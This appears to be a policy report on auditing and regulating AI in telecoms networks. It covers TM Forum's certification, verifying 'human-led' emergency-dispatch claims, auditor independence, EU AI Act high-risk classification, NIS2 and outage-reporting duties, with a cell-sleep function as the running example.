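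TM Forum's Trustworthy AI Governance Certification is meant to provide the missing evidence that AI can be trusted. TM Forum developed it with Accenture, with support from ServiceNow, Amazon Web Services and ten founding operators. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* reports that the certification will result from a multi-year collaboration, so as of October 2026 it is too new to have a track record.

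The framework covers policy, people, process and platform controls, and operators must produce evidence of how they apply these controls and how well they work. According to TelecomTV's *What’s up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex*, the framework will measure maturity, workforce readiness and operational accountability. These are mainly properties of an organisation. Evidence that a control works could include model test results, such as how quickly a monitor detects drift. But neither of TelecomTV's two accounts describes a required test of model behaviour, a maximum error rate or who will carry out the assessments.

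A process audit can still prevent accidents. AT&T's procedures required a peer review that nobody carried out, and an auditor who sampled past changes might have found other missing reviews before the outage. But the hillside failure, in which the function used a traffic count that was 45 minutes old, could have happened even if the operator had a drift policy, trained staff and an approved model. Only a test with a stalled feed would have revealed the fault.

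The certification's independence is also open to question. Accenture helps companies put AI governance into practice, and its responsible-AI chief sits on TM Forum's AI and Data Mission board. A second TM Forum certification, for running AI models as a service, raises a similar question. TM Forum (2026) named Mauritius Telecom, which plans to earn money from such services, as co-chair of the group that will define the criteria.

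Companies that know a field usually help write its standards, and criteria written without them might be impractical. The conflict of interest becomes serious if the same companies also judge whether a client or competitor meets the criteria. TM Forum could reduce it by publishing the criteria, naming the assessors and barring them from assessing companies they advise.

GSMA's roadmap for responsible AI helps operators track their own progress, and 19 have committed to using it. ITU's *Y.3062* (2025) provides a process and quantitative metrics for evaluating the trustworthiness of autonomous network functions. An operator could use such metrics in an assurance case, but it would still have to argue that a good score means callers get through.

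### Verifying the claim that decisions are "human-led"

Motorola Solutions, a supplier of AI for emergency services, promises in *Mission-critical intelligence* to "help ensure" that "mission-critical decisions are human-led". The company also says that users can easily check and override the AI's recommendations, and that it builds in "good friction" to prevent blind trust.

In the page's example, a 9-1-1 caller reports a heart attack, AI highlights keywords, the location appears on a map, and a drone with a defibrillator "is directly dispatched". Motorola Solutions does not say who dispatches it. A call taker may well do so, and an average drone response of 70 seconds leaves time for that, but a buyer cannot tell whether the person makes the decision, confirms it or only watches.

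To verify the claim, a buyer would need:

- a list of the decisions that count as mission-critical, including whether sending the drone is one of them
- a list of every command the software can send without approval, and a test in which the call taker does nothing, to see whether the drone leaves anyway
- logs of when each recommendation appeared, when the person responded and whether the person changed it
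- the results of planting wrong recommendations during ordinary shifts
- timed tests of the override, including during a surge of calls

The logs and planted errors matter most. Call takers who approve 998 of 1,000 recommendations within two seconds are probably not leading the decisions, even though they press the button each time, unless they also catch most planted errors. Catching 45 of 50 suggests that they are leading the decisions, and that the recommendations may simply be good and easy to check.

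Motorola Solutions also publishes AI labels that explain how its products use AI. These can help a buyer with the first two items, but not with how people behave in a particular control room, which depends on the customer's staffing as well as the product.

### Who checks the evidence

A supplier can examine its own function, the operator that buys it can test it, or an outside auditor can examine it.

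| | Access | Independence | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Usually full, including code, data and staff | None | Easy to repeat internally, but outsiders rarely see enough to try |
| Customer testing | The operator's own network and traffic, but often not the model or its training data | Independent of the supplier, though the operator may want the savings | Good while the supplier leaves the version unchanged |
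| Independent audit | Whatever a contract or law provides | Potentially strong, but weaker if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor | Good if the auditor preserves the evidence and publishes the method |

Auditors with the best access to an AI system tend to be the least independent. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not consider internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. But an internal team can correct a model before release, while an outside audit after deployment may find a problem only after it has caused harm.

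Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot with little access. Verma and colleagues cite ProPublica's audit of a tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation compared the tool's scores with public court records and reported racial bias. Outsiders have fewer such opportunities with a network, because the public can't see which cells were in sleep mode when calls failed.

IEC 61508 requires greater independence from assessors at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). An independent person may be enough at SIL 1, but SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. The Nimrod case shows that independence is not sufficient, since QinetiQ was a separate company and still approved reports it had not read. A customer should therefore find out what the auditor examined and whether it has ever refused approval.

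Repeatability is the easiest of the three to measure. TM Forum could give the Globe file to a second reviewer who has not seen the first reviewer's grades. A customer could have some confidence in the score if the two reviewers agreed on 31 of the 32 grades, but the difference between 3.41 and 3.23 would mean very little if they agreed on only 20.

The choice of evidence can matter as much as the choice of auditor. Suppose 2% of the cell-sleep function's decisions use data that are too old. Five examples selected by the operator will probably all look fine. If an auditor draws 200 decisions at random from the log, the chance of finding at least one bad decision is about 98%. The auditor needs a complete log with the time of each measurement and the right to choose which entries to open, but doesn't need access to the model.

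## What do laws and regulators require?

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, comes closest of any law to requiring the kind of log an auditor needs. Its strictest duties apply only to AI systems it classifies as high-risk, and the cell-sleep function probably isn't one. Older telecoms rules apply to network operators whatever technology they use, but the rules mostly concern failed calls and outages, not the models that may have contributed to them.

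### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An operator that builds its own cell-sleep function is both. If the function were high-risk, an auditor would rely mainly on three articles.

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
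| 12, logging | The system can record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor its operation | Which values a network function's log must contain |
| 14, human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely | How many errors the supervisors must catch |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | The system is suitably accurate and withstands faults and attacks, and its instructions state how accurate it is | What level of accuracy is suitable |

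Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. An auditor could argue that a stalled traffic feed is relevant because it can make the cell-sleep function dangerous. But a provider could log every estimate and command, but not the age of the traffic count, and still claim to have complied. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short, since the independent report on the Rogers outage came out about two years after the event.

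Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require a person to approve each decision. When a system makes decisions very quickly, an operator might comply by setting limits in advance and providing a reliable stop control. The deployer must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, but need not show what share of planted errors they catch.

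Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning in service to control feedback loops, such as when a model puts cells to sleep and then learns from the zeros those cells produce. An operator that freezes each version and retrains monthly might argue that this rule does not apply, although the same loop can form.

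Providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to examine a system before it enters service. Companies also have little detail to work from. The German-based internet industry association eco told the Commission in its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* that "appropriate" human oversight was ambiguous. It also asked how far deployers must verify logging they do not control, a question that applies to operators that rent a language model.

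Technical standards are supposed to fill in this detail, and under the Act a system built to the official standards is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

### When the duties start

Most high-risk duties under the EU AI Act were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates do not depend on when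 the standards appear.

A system already in service on the start date is exempt until its design changes significantly. An operator that launched the cell-sleep function in November 2027 might therefore avoid the duties for years, even if the function counted as high-risk. Monthly retraining with the same 24 inputs probably wouldn't count as a significant design change, but allowing the function to control the core as well probably would. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which matters for government-run public-safety networks.

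### Is all AI in telecoms high-risk?

Annex III covers AI intended as a "safety component" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, claims that "on the common interpretation" this includes AI for network automation, security and resilience in public communications networks.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interprets "safety component" much more narrowly. The component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would physically harm people or damage property. Systems that only support staff, provide information or improve efficiency do not qualify. A member state must also have designated the deployer as a critical entity.

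| Use of AI | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting network load, optimising the network or managing trouble tickets | No | The draft lists all three as having no direct safety function |
| Detecting intruders in the network | No | The Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes, if the deployer is a designated critical entity | It directly protects people and the building |
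| Classifying emergency calls or setting priorities for dispatch | Yes | Annex III lists this separately |
| Assessing whether a customer is creditworthy | Usually | Annex III lists this separately |

The broad claim is therefore wrong on security, where the exclusion comes from recital 55 of the Act itself, and it conflicts with the draft on most network automation. Some telecoms AI may still be high-risk, however. The Commission notes that AI in a product such as radio equipment or a rail system may be high-risk under product-safety rules even if the critical-infrastructure category does not cover it. Those rules make the AI high-risk only if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

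Oddly, software that can determine whether an emergency call connects is generally not classed as high-risk, even though software that helps call takers judge a call's urgency is.

### The test applied to the cell-sleep function

The cell-sleep function saves energy, so it is an optimisation system under the draft. Its forecasts also resemble load prediction, which the draft lists as not high-risk. Having a supervisor approve each decision would not change its classification, because the draft classifies systems by their intended purpose. The operator also could not avoid a high-risk classification by splitting a high-risk function among several agents, because the draft assesses connected agents as one system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

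Under the draft's reading, then, the function is not high-risk, whether or not the operator is a designated critical entity. This reading is somewhat reasonable, because it is odd to call a component that protects nobody a "safety component", and a broader reading could also cover the scheduler in every base station.

One good argument against the exclusion, though, comes from the draft's treatment of roads. The draft classes an AI system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that only analyses traffic flow without triggering changes. The cell-sleep function does trigger changes. The draft also explains the high-risk classification of intelligent traffic control partly by the risk that a malfunction could obstruct ambulances, and a blocked emergency call can delay an ambulance at least as long as a badly timed traffic light can.

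Recital 55 provides another argument because it describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure *or* people's health and safety. The draft concentrates on physical integrity, but a sleeping cell that leaves a driver without a signal does not physically damage the network. The Act's 2024 definition also covered components whose failure endangers people, which may be the source of the broad claim. The Omnibus has since changed that definition, so commentary based on the older wording may be out of date.

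The electricity examples on the European Commission's online platform are closer to the cell-sleep function but do not settle whether it is high-risk. In one, an AI system forecasts power grid imbalances every 15 minutes under human supervision. A bad forecast could disrupt the supply, but the Commission sees no direct link to harm and does not consider the system high-risk. The cell-sleep model also makes 15-minute forecasts, but its output switches off equipment automatically. In another pair of examples, which engineers might have trouble telling apart, an anomaly detector that supports decisions about critical grid functions is high-risk, while one that flags anomalies for a person to check is not.

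The narrow reading also has odd results for protective software. Suppose the operator adds a second AI model that blocks unsafe sleep commands. Because this monitor exists to protect callers, it is closer to being a safety component than the function it supervises is. Under the draft, it would probably still not count as one, because it protects callers and not the infrastructure. If the final guidelines did cover it, the operator would face new duties for adding protection to an unregulated function. A check using fixed rules written by engineers would avoid the problem, since the Act generally does not treat such rules as AI.

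The general principles part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) confirms that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An operator that relies on the draft should keep a written record of its reasoning, and should not assume that a court would accept that reasoning after a death.

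### How the Critical Entities Resilience Directive affects the answer

The requirement that the deployer be a designated critical entity comes from the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive. Under the directive, member states had until July 2026 to identify the organisations whose failure would significantly disrupt essential services. These can include public communications network providers, data centres, cloud providers and internet exchanges.

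For most sectors, designation under the CER Directive brings duties such as risk assessments and resilience plans. The directive exempts digital infrastructure from these duties because another law, NIS2, already covers it. Designation therefore changes little for a mobile operator under the directive itself, but under the Commission's draft it determines whether a safety component counts as high-risk.

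Two operators could run identical fire-alarm software but have different duties because only one is a designated entity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, highlights this consequence. The draft lets designated entities withhold their status from suppliers, so a supplier may not know whether a customer needs a compliant product. Someone whose emergency call failed may also have no way of knowing which rules applied.

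A court might also reject the Commission's condition of designation. The AI Act borrows the CER Directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers any network or system necessary for an essential service and does not mention designation. The Commission's reading does have the advantage of a clear list.

### What the industry has asked for

The telecoms industry has wanted a narrow high-risk category for some time. GSMA's *Policy Guide EU AI Act* (2024) argued that the EU must exclude uses specific to mobile operators from it. The draft excludes most of the AI that operators use to run their networks, though it does not go as far as GSMA wanted.

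In their comments on the Omnibus on behalf of European operators, Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) focused on timing. They asked for at least a year between the standards' publication and the start of the duties, and for a single start date in August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the duties but kept two start dates and tied neither to the standards.

The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July 2026, and according to Legal 500, the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November. BSA, an association of software companies, responded with *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026). BSA wants the Commission to state that a system is not a safety component if a person reviews its output and it cannot act directly on what it analyses. It also wants the examples of safety functions to no longer include systems that supervise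 another safety system.

The first request has some merit for a tool that only gives advice, because a wrong suggestion harms nobody unless someone acts on it. But this safeguard depends on reviewers catching wrong suggestions, and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to assume they do without measuring how often. The second request would exempt some runtime monitors from the duties. BSA argues that a supervisory system's failure does not directly endanger anyone. That may be true while the supervised system is working, but the monitor matters most when that system has failed.

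### Rules that apply whatever the technology

An operator whose AI falls outside the high-risk category still has to connect emergency calls, manage risks to its network and report serious outages. Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *AI Regulation in Telecommunications*, compared laws in ten countries and found that telecoms rules took little account of AI-specific problems such as model drift and opaque decisions. That is a gap, but it also means that an operator is still bound by these rules when a model is at fault.

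In the EU, the main security law is the NIS2 Directive, which member states apply through national legislation. *ETNO-GSMA feedback on draft implementing act under the NIS2 Directive* explains that it took over the telecoms security rules previously in the European Electronic Communications Code. NIS2 defines an incident to include any event that compromises the availability of a service, so it covers a bad configuration or a faulty model as well as an attack. Operators must manage such risks, including those from suppliers, and plan for backup and recovery. Their senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures.

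The Electronic Communications Code still covers emergency calls. In the UK, operators have similar duties under the Communications Act 2003, which Parliament strengthened in 2021, and under conditions set by the regulator, Ofcom.

| | Emergency calls | Reporting a serious outage |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Voice providers must take all necessary measures to keep access to emergency services uninterrupted | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification |
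| UK | Much the same duty, under Ofcom's conditions | To Ofcom, as soon as reasonably practicable |
| US | Mobile operators must pass all 911 calls to the emergency call centres | Under the rules in force during AT&T's 2024 outage, notification within two hours of discovery, an initial report within 72 hours and a final report within 30 days |

The EU rules may change again. The Commission has proposed amending NIS2 alongside the Cybersecurity Act, and Connect Europe and GSMA Europe (2026) have responded to the proposal.

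These duties are enforceable even though they do not mention AI. In 2024 Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million over a failure of the UK's emergency call service in June 2023, when nearly 14,000 call attempts did not get through. A configuration error caused the original fault. BT's first attempt to switch to its backup system failed because the instructions were poor and staff were unfamiliar with the procedure. Ofcom also found that BT lacked adequate warning systems. An operator whose cell-sleep function blocked emergency calls on that scale could expect a similar penalty, and would have to show that it had prepared for the function to fail.

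Reporting deadlines in the EU and the US start when the operator notices the problem, so poor monitoring postpones the duty to report. Optus took about 13 hours to learn that emergency calls were failing. With the same delay in the EU, an operator could send its early warning about 37 hours after the outage began and still meet the 24-hour deadline. However, a regulator can penalise the poor monitoring itself, as Ofcom did.

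The rules leave a bigger gap for small failures. An hour without the hillside cell would fall far short of the FCC's usual reporting threshold. The EU's NIS2 is somewhat better suited to such a case because it counts an incident as significant if it can cause considerable damage to other people. A single blocked call that led to a death might qualify, but the operator would first have to connect the death with the sleeping cell. A function that blocks a few callers a month could therefore remain outside the AI Act's high-risk duties and never lead to an outage report.

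None of these general duties specifies what an AI function must record about each decision. After a serious failure, a regulator can demand any information the operator has, but it cannot recover a model version or input snapshot that nobody saved.

### Advice without legal force

In 2020, a study commissioned by the Dutch telecoms regulator, then called Agentschap Telecom, advised it on supervising AI in telecoms networks according to risk. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the AI Act and the use of language-model agents in networks.

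In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes such as pumping water or generating power. They advise operators to check whether AI suits the task, test it before and during use, keep people responsible for safety, and make sure the system can fail without stopping essential operations. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions.

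The guidance creates no legal duties and was not written mainly for mobile networks. It applies most directly to the power and cooling equipment at a telecoms site. But the cell-sleep function switches physical equipment on and off, so its operator would struggle to explain why the advice about failing safely should not apply.

In September 2026 the Indian telecoms regulator called for AI in networks to keep logs of its decisions and for people to be able to override it. This is closer to what an auditor of the cell-sleep function needs than anything in the general outage rules. Such a call does not bind operators until the government or the regulator turns it into a licence condition or regulation. Even then, a rule that required only "decision logs" might not cover the age of the traffic count or the model version.

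Non-binding guidance can still influence a legal case. NIS2 requires measures that are appropriate given the state of the art, but does not list them all. After a serious failure, an investigator could use published guidance as evidence of what a competent operator should have known. An operator that decided not to keep decision logs or test its fallback should therefore be able to show its reasons at the time.
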